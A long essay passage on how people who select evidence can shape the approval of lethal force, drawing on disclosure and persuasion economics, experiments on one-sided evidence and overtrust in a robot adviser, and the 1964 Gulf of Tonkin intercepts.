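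Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of a binding rule with examples. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Schools decide how coarse their grades will be before they know who will get which grade. They also show that the outcome stays the same even if the curator may hide his result, as long as he can't fake evidence and the approver knows which test he ran. Software fits the assumption of a binding rule fairly well, since code applies one cut-off to every case until somebody changes it. It fits the assumption that the approver knows the test badly, since an officer looking at a "pattern match" may have no idea where the cut-off lies.

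Suppose the approver believes that the flag catches all 30 rightful cases and only 7 of the other 70. She would then put the probability that a flagged case is rightful at 30 in 37, or 81%, and approve it without much worry. If the curator lowers the cut-off until every phone matches, and she still believes this, she approves all 100 cases, 70 of them wrongly. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their result as an upper limit on what a sender can gain from any form of communication, but the limit applies only to a receiver who understands the situation she is in.

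Counting the flags gives her some protection. She expects 37 in 100 nominations, so if 60 arrive she can work out that at most half of those meet the standard. To do this she needs to know the number of nominations, which a screen showing only flagged cases omits, and the true share that meet the standard. Her estimate of that share probably comes from reports on earlier operations, which the curator's side often writes. If she thinks the share is 60%, she will consent without any flag. Counting also doesn't help against a curator who cares *which* cases she approves, since a ruler with a list of opponents could keep the total at 37 and swap in their names.

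At the other extreme, the approver knows that the curator can say whatever he likes and that nobody can check it. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the judge then ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. The same 100 cases can therefore produce 0, 30, 60 or 100 approvals, depending on what the approver can verify and what she believes about the rule. An honest curator has good reason to want a rule that the approver can inspect, because without one a suspicious approver will refuse his 30 good cases too.

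### When silence counts against the curator

An older line of theory reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent or be vague, but he can't lie. If he says a box holds "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes that it is empty. Since every vague statement earns him the lowest price consistent with it, he might as well state the true number.

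Economists call this *unravelling*. The seller with the fullest box says so, because he doesn't want buyers to mistake it for an average one. Buyers then know that a silent seller has one of the remaining boxes, so the seller with the next-fullest box has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the empty box. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters.

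An approver of force could read files the same way, taking "at least two informants" to mean two and "no children visible in the sampled footage" to mean that there were children in the rest. In the example of the 100 arrests, a curator who can prove which cases meet the standard would do so for the 30 that do, and the approver would refuse the 70 he said nothing about. As long as what he said was true, she would get the benefit of full disclosure without a law requiring it.

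In Grossman's model, buyers can rely on the seller's statements because they can check them afterwards. A customer who weighs a diamond and finds it lighter than the seller claimed can return it. Where quality is hard to describe, as with a car, the seller can offer a guarantee against breakdown instead, and a seller who won't offer one looks suspicious. An air strike can't be undone, so the nearest equivalent would be a penalty for an agency whose nominations turn out to be wrong. That would require someone outside the agency to discover the errors.

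### Why yes-or-no decisions weaken the result

The apple buyer can pay slightly more for one extra apple, so every seller gains by separating himself from slightly worse ones. An approver who can only say yes or no cannot reward a slightly better case. Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that when there are only two possible decisions and cases vary finely enough, a curator who must tell the truth but has not bound himself to any rule can still do as well as one bound to the ideal rule.

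*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) gives an example about a shopper that also applies to an approver. Suppose the probability that a case meets the standard can be anything from 0 to 1, all values are equally common, and the approver's threshold is 0.75. With full disclosure, she approves a quarter of the cases. If the curator instead tells her only that the probability is "at least 0.5" for every case in the upper half, which is true, those cases average 0.75, so she approves all of them, twice as many as before.

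No curator gains by revealing his case's true figure. A curator with a case at 0.9 could prove it but already has his approval, and one with a case at 0.4 can't truthfully claim 0.5. The approver therefore approves weaker cases along with strong ones, and she would have refused half of the cases she approves if she had seen their true figures.

Extreme scepticism would still defeat this. If she treats "at least 0.5" as exactly 0.5, she refuses, and a curator whose case is at 0.9 has to prove it. Both patterns of behaviour are stable, and Shishkin and colleagues find that everything in between can be stable too. The theory doesn't determine which pattern a real office will settle into, but the approver has good reason to insist on the sceptical one, since the average vague file is worth nothing to her anyway. Giving her more possible answers should also help. If she can authorise questioning,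 a search or an arrest depending on the strength of the case, the curator has more reason to show how strong it is, though he still may not show everything.

Limited attention causes a separate problem, which Milgrom analyses in the same 1981 article. If the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, there is an equilibrium in which he always reports the most favourable ones. She assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he showed her, so she isn't fooled. But an approver whose screen has room for only three informant reports still can't distinguish a suspect whom 20 informants have accused from one whom three have accused and 17 have cleared, so she has to give the same answer for both.

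### When the approver can't tell what the curator holds

Suspicion of silence works only if the approver knows that the curator has evidence to withhold. Milgrom says that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves the harder case, in which the buyer can't, to others. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) uses that case to explain why company managers hold back forecasts whose release would move the share price. A manager who has bad news can stay silent and be taken for one who has no news. More generally, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that he has no more.

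Suppose the detective from the previous section brings the magistrate 100 applications to raid flats, each with an informant's claim that the tenant keeps guns there. She knows from past experience that 80 of them meet the standard, and her threshold is again 0.5. The police have also kept a surveillance log on half the flats, and a log always shows whether the informant was right. So 40 logs support the raid and 10 show that the tenant has moved out.

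The detective attaches the 40 helpful logs and withholds the other 10. The magistrate then has 60 files without a log. The police never watched the flat in 50 of them, and 40 of those 50 raids would be rightful. In the other ten, the detective hid the log. She can work all this out, but she still puts the chance that a file without a log meets the standard at 40 in 60, or two-thirds. That is above her threshold, so she signs all 100 warrants. Twenty raids are wrongful, ten because he hid a log and ten because nobody knew the raid would be wrongful. Only the first ten approvals are captured, and she can't distinguish them from the honest errors.

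If the police had watched every flat, silence would have given him away. In general, let $h$ be the share of cases in which the curator holds decisive evidence. The probability that a silent file meets the standard is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{1-hp}.$$

This falls as $h$ rises and reaches zero when he always holds the evidence. With these numbers, it drops below 0.5 once the police have logs on more than three-quarters of the flats. Above that level, she should refuse files without a log, and hiding a log gains him nothing. But she would also refuse many honest applications for flats that nobody had watched.

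So the magistrate needs to know what evidence the police have, even if she doesn't know what it says. A list of the flats under surveillance would be enough. She could then approve the 50 applications where no log exists, insist on seeing the log in the others, and cut the wrongful raids from 20 to 10. The Dutch pilots at Hawija seem not to have known even what evidence existed, so they had no particular reason to wonder what the CIA had written.

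Secrecy also makes missing evidence harder to interpret. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier work in which, when disclosure has drawbacks, curators reveal only evidence that is good enough to outweigh them. An agency that risks exposing an informant whenever it shares a report will hold back middling reports as well as damning ones. An approver who assumes the worst about every gap will therefore often be wrong.

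The paper finds that people certify the age of fresh observations and leave sufficiently stale ones undated. An approver who sees an undated satellite image should therefore suspect that it is old, but she can't tell whether it is six months old or ten years old, a difference that would have mattered at Minab. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that a sender may also withhold good evidence that carries no date, so that it looks fresh when he releases it later. Dates don't fully solve the problem, because the sender then withholds bad evidence until it is too old to hurt him.

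All of this assumes that the approver draws the right conclusion from missing evidence. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists naive receivers among the known obstacles to unravelling, and experiments have tested how people respond to silence.

### Choosing which option faces the veto

So far, we have treated the content of the request as fixed. But whoever writes the request also decides what the approver can say yes to, which gives him power even if she knows every fact. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, study this with school budgets. A school board that wants to spend as much as possible proposes one figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set in advance by law. The voters can't choose their preferred amount, so they accept any proposal they prefer to the fallback.

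The same thing can happen with force. Suppose the options run from 0, doing nothing, to 1, bombing the building. The approver thinks the situation calls for about 0.3, a small raid to arrest one man, and dislikes too much force as much as too little. If her only choices are 0.6 and 0, she is indifferent, because both are equally far from what she wants. A proposer who likes force can therefore, without hiding anything, get twice as much of it as she thinks right.

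The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse. If doing nothing seemed as bad to the approver as an option at −0.2, she would accept anything up to 0.8. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it. In a request for force, however, the proposer usually describes the fallback. If he says the target is leaving the city tonight, refusal looks much worse, and the approver may have no way to check the claim.

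They also note an odd implication of their model. Voters can be better off when the board may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a budget then no longer closes the schools. By the same logic, an approver might resist excessive requests more easily if units could take some mild step without her consent, such as watching the house, because refusal would then mean continued surveillance instead of no action at all.

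Agenda control alone is not capture, since the approver who accepts 0.6 would also accept it if shown the evidence fairly. It becomes capture if the curator knew a small arrest team was available and left that out because the approver would have sent the request back to ask for the team.

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who chooses both the proposal and the evidence the approver sees. On its scale, 0 is the present situation and 1 is what the proposer wants. Suppose the approver's own best level is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, where a negative number means that she would rather pull back. With no further information, she refuses every increase, because on average she wants none. If she learned her best level exactly, the proposer's best offer would be 2/3, and it would pass one time in three. But he can arrange for her to learn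 only whether her best level is above −1/3. If it is, it averages 1/3, which is just high enough for her to accept 2/3. The same proposal now passes two times in three. The paper finds that this added power is greatest when the two sides start far apart, which is when a veto matters most.

A proposer may also get more than one attempt. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, each fitted to whatever the last vote left in place, gets her favourite outcome from any starting point. The result applies to bodies that vote and requires a rich enough set of options, so it is more relevant to a detention board than to a single commander.

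These models probably exaggerate the proposer's power over a commander who can ask for alternatives. Rosenthal (2012) himself says in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The Dutch pilot got the Hawija attack moved to a later hour by telling the planner which change he wanted and why, which a voter facing a school budget can't do. But an approver can't ask for a milder option she doesn't know exists, and unless she has another source, such as a rival presenter, she learns about her options from the same person who chose the one in front of her.

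## How people judge incomplete evidence

The approver in the disclosure models works out exactly what a gap in the file implies. Psychologists and economists have tested real people on similar problems since the 1970s and found that they usually make some allowance for what they can't see, but too little, even when they know something is missing.

### A diagram with missing branches

Engineers use a fault tree to lay out the ways a machine can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed car mechanics a tree for a car that won't start and asked them to divide 100 such cars among the main causes. Some mechanics saw all seven main branches, including one for "other problems", and others saw a tree with three branches removed. The second group should have put all the cars that belonged to the missing branches under "other problems", but their figure for that branch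 rose only about half as much as it should have.

Suppose the first group blamed the three branches for 40 cars in 100. The second group would then have added about 20 cars to "other problems" and spread the remaining 20 over the causes still on the page, making those causes look more common than they were. An approver could make the same mistake with a file that lists three explanations for why a man's phone was near a bomb site. If the curator has removed a fourth explanation, that the man delivers bread on that street every morning, the other three will all look more likely.

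In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall. Roughly, people may not think of causes they can't see (availability), may be unsure what belongs under "other" (ambiguity), or may believe that the tree they are shown is complete (credibility). That belief is sensible when the curator is honest, but it also makes a dishonest curator's omissions more effective.

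Expertise only partly helps people account for missing evidence. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compares people who know more and less about the subject of a fault tree. The better-informed people were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Car mechanics made about half the adjustment needed.

### One side of a lawsuit

The mechanics didn't know that their tree was incomplete, but Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, told participants repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that their evidence was incomplete. In the first of four experiments, 137 students at San Jose State University read neutral summaries of six court cases. In one case, a union representative sued for false arrest after a drugstore manager had him arrested for trespassing because he wouldn't stop talking to employees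 on the shop floor.

For some cases, a student then read only the plaintiff's arguments, and for others only the defendant's. A separate group, the "jurors", read both sides and voted. The students who had read one side predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

The experimenters chose at random which side's arguments each student read. Students who read the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors, who also made predictions, averaged 11.3. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the summary. Someone who knew that the manager had never before enforced his rule, and that the union contract allowed it, could guess what either side would say. If the students had allowed fully for the missing side, the two groups would have made about the same predictions on average.

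The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident, although they were no more accurate overall. Each student gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number. These ranges averaged 10.4 votes for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. Brenner and colleagues think that people feel confident when the evidence is consistent, and one side's story is more consistent than two. Students with partial information also grew more confident over the six cases, while those who had read both sides grew less confident. An approver who reads one-sided files all day might become more confident in the same way, though six cases are too few to show it.

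A third experiment, with 203 students, replaced the written arguments with videos of actors playing lawyers, who spoke for nearly four minutes each. The gap between the two groups' predictions grew to almost five votes out of 20. In the first experiment, the gap was largest when both sides had strong arguments and the jurors split almost evenly. An approver is also most likely to be undecided in such cases.

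All the participants were students working for course credit, and they predicted other people's votes instead of making a decision with consequences. But Brenner and colleagues also mention that, according to observers of mock trials, real litigants are often surprised by how strong the other side's case is, even when the litigants knew its general form in advance.

### Senders who stay silent

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory of disclosure with a laboratory game. A sender learns a secret number and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. If unravelling worked, the receiver would take silence to mean the lowest possible number.

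In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, so senders could gain by withholding. The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld. The argument that whoever controls what an approver sees also controls the veto depends on that person being able to predict the approver's reactions, which these senders could do without special training.

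The receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who approve force often get little feedback about whether a target was legitimate.

The example of the magistrate and the hidden surveillance logs shows how much a partial adjustment could matter. Suppose 80 of the 100 raids are still justified, but the police have logs on 90 flats instead of 50. The detective attaches the 72 logs that help him and hides the other 18. Of the 28 raids whose files then have no log, only eight are justified. Their true chance of being justified is 29%, well below the even chance the magistrate requires, so she should refuse them.

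Suppose that, like the mechanics, she adjusts only half as far as she should. She starts at 80% and should come down to 29%, but she stops at about 54% and signs all 28. Twenty of the raids are wrongful, 18 of them because of hidden logs. She wouldn't start refusing such files until the police had logs on about 94 of the 100 flats, compared with about 75 for a perfectly rational magistrate. The one-half figure comes from a study of cars, so a real magistrate might adjust more or less.

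### Robots that advise on killing

Studies of machine advice usually test whether people accept a bad recommendation, not how they judge incomplete evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

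The robot had been introduced as fallible, but its advice was random. It disagreed with participants in half of the 12 rounds, whatever the right answer was. When it disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 American adults recruited online for the second did so 67% of the time. Participants almost never changed their identification when the robot agreed.

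The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their second answers were right only 54% of the time. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than tossing a coin. This could happen because the robot disagreed at random with people who were usually right, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

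Participants who changed their answers had been much less confident in them than those who kept theirs, and those who thought the robot more intelligent followed it more. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. These results therefore don't show that people will follow any machine against their better judgment. Someone who is right 72% of the time *should* switch if she believes the machine is right more often than that. The participants' mistake was to believe this about the robot when nothing in the task supported it.

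It would also have been hard to correct. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with such a person in about four rounds out of 12, if their errors were independent. The random robot disagreed in six. Nobody learned the right answers during the task, so two extra disagreements were only a weak sign that the robot was unreliable.

A humanlike appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain device that gave its verdict in a text box. But Holbrook and colleagues didn't test the same advice from a human, so their experiments can't show how much of the deference depended on the adviser being a machine.

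### Deference and omission

An approver can therefore make two mistakes. She may have the relevant evidence but give a recommendation too much weight because it comes from a machine. Or she may judge everything on her screen sensibly but allow too little for what is missing. Only the second mistake is specific to control of the display. The robot's partners saw the same images whether it agreed or not, and Brenner's students got no recommendation.

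The difference affects which remedies can work. Removing the recommendation from the screen would stop the approver from deferring to it, but she would still be reading a file without the awkward log, which the curator had removed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, writes that software can shift a person's attention and confidence while she remains responsible for the final decision. The paper is philosophical and reports no new experiment. Still, a display that hides evidence and adds a recommendation could plausibly cause both mistakes at once.

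The two mistakes may also bias decisions in different directions. Holbrook's participants switched from "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse, so bad advice to hold fire was more persuasive than bad advice to shoot. A curator who wants approvals will usually select evidence that favours force. An approver's reluctance to kill may not protect against this, because the curator can leave out the evidence that would arouse it.

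Measuring the two effects separately would take an experiment with four groups. Half the approvers would get a full file and half would get one with evidence removed. Within each half, some would receive a recommendation from software and others would receive the same recommendation from a human analyst. Comparing the software and analyst groups would measure the extra influence of a machine's recommendation, and comparing the full-file and reduced-file groups would measure the effect of omitting evidence.

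### What reduced the effect

General warnings weren't enough. Brenner's students were reminded with every case that the jurors knew more than they did, and Holbrook's robot described itself as fallible and said the decisions were up to the participant. Neither study had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

A specific question worked much better. In Brenner's fourth experiment, 149 Stanford students each read one side of two civil cases. Before making their predictions, half of them ticked one of five boxes to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The predictions of students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes out of 20 without the question and by 2.7 with it. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the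 ones they had seen. The others had probably failed to think about the missing side, rather than assumed it was weak.

An approval screen could ask a similar question, such as how strong the case against the strike is likely to be. A rule would have to require this, since the curator may design the screen. The question would probably help less than it did at Stanford. Students there could work out the missing arguments from the summary, but reviewers can't work out what is in a surveillance log they haven't seen. A reviewer at Minab who had imagined the case against the strike might have asked how old the imagery was, but would have had no particular reason to think of a school.

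A popular proposal is to have approvers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. All of Holbrook's participants committed to an answer first, and they still usually abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Because no group skipped this step, the experiments can't show whether it reduced deference. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But if an approver forms her first judgment from a selective file, the curator has already influenced it. Recording that judgment may be most useful later, when an inquiry can see how often she changed her mind and in which direction.

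### From students to trained approvers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to commanders and judges. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real targeting and call for studies with military, police and emergency medical staff.

Trained approvers know what a normal file contains, as the Danish intelligence officers did when they judged a file too weak, and they can send a request back, which the students could not do. But the mechanics were professionals too, and knowing how cars fail should make a missing cause easier to spot than a missing fact about one particular building. The experimenters chose what to leave out at random or for convenience, but a curator can leave out the one item that would lead to a refusal. Trained approvers probably make the same mistake to a lesser degree, and a skilled curator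 could offset part of their advantage.

Even a small error by the approver can help the curator. In Brenner's first experiment, reading one side moved predictions by between one and two votes out of 20, or roughly 5 to 9 percentage points. An error of that size matters in the example of the 100 nominated arrests because the curator adds weak cases until the approver is only just willing to consent, though it wouldn't get a hopeless application approved. If she means to insist on a 50% chance but overrates every flagged case by five points, she is accepting 45%. The maximum number of approvals he can obtain then rises from 60 to about 67, and the extra seven are all wrongful.

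## Selected and reinterpreted intelligence: the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

In the laboratory studies, experimenters chose which evidence to withhold from people. In August 1964, American intelligence staff made similar choices about what reached the president, the defence secretary and Congress. Historians can now compare much of the intelligence these staff had with what they passed on.

Nobody disputes that three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August. On the night of 4 August the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack, and the *Turner Joy* fired over 300 rounds at contacts on its radar. A navy pilot overhead saw no boats. US aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next morning. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorised President Lyndon Johnson to take "all necessary measures"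 against further attacks and became his legal basis for the war.

There was no second attack. The fullest account of the intercepted messages is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an article by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency published it internally in 2001 and released it to the public in 2005.

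### What happened to the messages

US Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, understood an order to three North Vietnamese boats as an instruction to prepare for military operations, and sent an urgent warning that the boats might attack the destroyers. The order named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase the Marines read as "military operations" can also mean a long voyage. A navy post at San Miguel in the Philippines thought the same order was about refuelling a damaged boat, but it gave its report a lower priority, so the report came out two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. Almost at the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported that the only torpedo boat named in its warning was under tow.

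Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, soon doubted that most of the battle had happened. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he blamed freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" for many of the reports and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action, though he still believed the first ambush was real. That afternoon in Washington, an NSA translation arrived that looked like North Vietnam's own report on the battle. It said the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing in the attack, and two of them came from this one translation.

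San Miguel had translated the same passage as "two comrades". Two dead sailors would fit the real battle of 2 August, whereas two lost ships fitted Herrick's report that he had sunk two boats on the night of 4 August. In its first summary of the incident, NSA said that the message "confirmed" the sinkings. The original Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's archive, so nobody can establish how the translation changed from "comrades" to "ships".

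NSA had also joined two messages into one. The first, about the losses, probably concerned 2 August. In the second, which San Miguel reported separately, observers said they had seen aircraft fall into the sea. They had probably seen flares that American planes dropped on the night of 4 August. Joining the messages made the deaths from the earlier battle seem to have happened in the later one.

The times would have exposed the mistake. The North Vietnamese filed the message for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and almost an hour before they stopped. Somebody first had to write it, encrypt it and probably relay it through a headquarters, so the author must have composed it at about the time of the first shots and could not have been reporting how the battle ended. According to Hanyok, the NSA translation gave neither the filing time nor the time of interception,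 so readers in Washington knew only that the message had reached them after the shooting was over. The translation also had no blank "time of message" field that might have prompted them to ask.

The team that issued the translation had perhaps fewer than ten people, working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. They weren't sure which battle the message described. One linguist recalled that they decided by what amounted to a coin toss, swayed by the message being on the air during the reported attack. The translation did not mention their doubt.

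Over the next few days NSA took other fragments out of context in its summaries. One summary quoted a message as saying "Khoai had met the enemy"; Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boats. In San Miguel's version the message was an instruction, sent hours after the supposed battle, about what one boat should do *when* it met the enemy. Another summary said that two aircraft, presumably North Vietnamese, had apparently shadowed the destroyers. The source was a merchant ship's report of two propeller planes, which were probably American. The summaries did not cite the original reports, though the rules for such documents required it, so a sceptical reader could not easily look them up.

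NSA's summaries also never mentioned that the Americans intercepted no attack orders on the night of 4 August. On the 2nd, the Americans had intercepted both orders to the attacking boats and reports of the destroyer's position. The only position report the North Vietnamese sent during the supposed battle on the 4th was hours old and off by about eighty nautical miles. On 6 August the Americans also intercepted a North Vietnamese review of the recent fighting, which covered the 2nd and the 5th but had nothing for the 4th, and no evaluation of the incident used it.

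McNamara found the evidence in one summary "insufficient for his purposes". NSA then asked the listening team on the *Maddox* for every intercept that "provides proof" of the attack. Such wording directs people to look for supporting material. If NSA had asked what the North Vietnamese navy was doing that night, the team would have answered that it was towing damaged boats. The team replied within five hours that it had no proof. Its reply came in the early hours of 7 August in Washington, the day Congress voted.

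### The 90 percent figure

Hanyok concludes that NSA denied decision makers a "complete and objective narrative" of 4 August by giving them only intercept material that supported the claim of an attack. He thinks the staff believed in the attack, wanted to back up the navy and explained away whatever didn't fit. He found no conspiracy and no forged intercepts. He writes that the fragments were genuine but that NSA had taken them out of context, although the U.S. Naval Institute article says he found some intercepts to be falsified.

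The same article says that almost 90 percent of the intercepts that gave a conflicting account were kept out of reports to the Pentagon and the White House. Hanyok makes a narrower claim, that nearly 90 percent of the relevant intelligence was missing from the summaries issued after the incident and from a chronology that NSA finished in October 1964. His count is for the chronology, which left out 53 of 59 relevant reports. Those 59 date from 3 to 6 August, so some of them didn't exist when Johnson ordered the strikes, and the figure can't be used to measure how much was missing from what he saw on 4 August. The chronology mattered later because congressional investigators in 1968 and 1975 received their material from it.

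### The agency's reply

Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, answered Hanyok in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepts that no attack took place but denies that anyone kept evidence from the administration. He says NSA sent all its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other customers as it produced them, including those that cast doubt on the attack. One manager from the time recalled that officials wanted all the intercepts so that they could do their own analysis, and "weren't overly interested in what we thought". If that is right, a selective summary could not hide anything from officials who read the reports themselves. In its first summary, sent after the order to strike but before the aircraft took off, NSA reported that the boats named in the original warning had apparently not taken part.

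Giles also points out that the doubt about "comrades" and "boats" reached the president, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agency hid its uncertainties. He quotes McNamara telling senators in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor", and infers that the strikes rested mainly on the sailors' reports. He describes the October chronology as an internal history with few readers. He also argues that NSA could not contradict eyewitnesses who were sure they had been attacked, because the intercepts alone could not prove that no attack took place.

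*A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) cites the transcript of the 1968 hearing to show that the phrase "not the deciding factor" came from Senator Stuart Symington. He offered it after other senators had questioned McNamara harshly, and McNamara merely agreed. This correction helps Hanyok less than it seems to, because Symington had just asked McNamara whether he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts, and McNamara had said yes.

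The records of the day are better evidence than McNamara's account four years later. Hanyok, drawing on a 1965 study of how commanders handled the incident, reports that at about four in the afternoon McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the US commander in the Pacific, discussed the possibility that there had been no attack. McNamara decided to wait for a definite report before letting the strike go ahead. About ninety minutes later Sharp called back, convinced by the message about two sacrificed ships. He told a general that it "pins it down better than anything so far". San Miguel's version, which referred to comrades rather than ships, had been part of the reason for his doubt. That evening McNamara told the National Security Council that "only highly classified information nails down the incident", according to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National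 Security Council*. The intercepts were probably not the only reason for the strikes, but without the translation the strikes might well have been delayed, and daylight searches for wreckage would have followed.

Johnson also heard the wrong reason for doubting the evidence. He recalled experts telling him that "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men, but Hanyok says that the Vietnamese word for comrade cannot mean a boat. Johnson was told that one word was ambiguous, when in fact two translations contradicted each other and checking the original text could have shown which was right.

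NSA was also less candid about the boats in the first summary than its admission makes it sound. After ruling out the boats in the warning, it suggested that others had attacked from a base further south, but it had no intercept to support this. The boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculates that they would have had to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour. A memorandum of August 1964 shows that the chronology began as a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency.

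Giles probably has the stronger argument about distribution, though. Hanyok himself thinks that San Miguel's reports were circulating among officials on the afternoon of the 4th, so the claim that they received only supporting material is too strong. But presidents and defence secretaries don't read dozens of intercept reports in the middle of a crisis. They rely on somebody to notice that the report about towing cancels the warning about an attack. The summaries were the place to point that out, but by 6 August one of them included the claim that North Vietnamese messages "demonstrate irrefutably" that the boats had fought the destroyers.

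### Was the president's approval captured?

Johnson's approval counts as captured only if he would have refused on a fair view of the evidence and somebody shaped what he saw to prevent that refusal. His response to a later incident is some evidence that he might have refused. On 18 September 1964, two other destroyers in the gulf fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed as many as five sinkings. No intercept supported the claims, and Johnson ordered no strike. In his statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Gulf of Tonkin, The 1964 Incidents* (1968), McNamara attributed that decision to unresolved doubts about the attack. But by September Johnson already had his resolution from Congress and had less to gain from a second round of bombing.

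The evidence from 4 August points the other way. By Hanyok's timeline, Johnson had approved a strike before the NSA translation arrived. He was running for re-election against Barry Goldwater, a hawk, and had strong reason not to look weak. At the evening meeting, with Johnson present, Carl Rowan, who ran the US Information Agency, asked whether they knew for a fact that the attack had happened. McNamara replied, "We will know definitely in the morning," but the strike went ahead that night.

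Johnson also helped shape the evidence he was shown. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that his people had instructions to give only the facts, "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence", and that everyone knew the president disliked uncertainty. An approver who makes it known that he dislikes doubts will tend to get files that omit them, even if nobody means to deceive him.

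The condition about the curator's reason is even harder to meet. The translation that settled the decision to strike looks like a mistake by tired people. The skewing that Hanyok calls deliberate began in the summaries late on 4 August, after the order had gone out. The staff seem to have been supporting a story they believed, and he found no sign that the White House had pressured them. Admiral Sharp is a more convincing victim than Johnson, since he had real doubts and a false translation removed them, but nobody has shown that NSA changed the word to persuade him. The staff's sincerity didn't make the file more accurate, because people who drop contrary reports they are sure are wrong can produce much the same summary as people who are lying.

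### Was the approval of Congress captured?

Congress was further from the evidence than the president, because it voted on McNamara's description of what NSA had told him. By his own account, he told the senators on 6 August that radar and sonar readings were open to argument, but that intelligence of a "highly classified and unimpeachable nature" put the attack beyond question. The president had at least heard that one word was in dispute and that certainty would have to wait until morning, but calling the intelligence "unimpeachable" ruled out both caveats.

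McNamara was also not fully open with senators about why North Vietnam might have attacked. On the night of 30 July, South Vietnamese crews had shelled two North Vietnamese islands in a covert programme that the Pentagon oversaw. McNamara told the senators about the shelling but insisted that the US Navy had no part in it and did not know about it. On the morning after the first attack, he had told Johnson in a recorded call quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute that the raids and the destroyer's presence had "undoubtedly led them to connect the two events".

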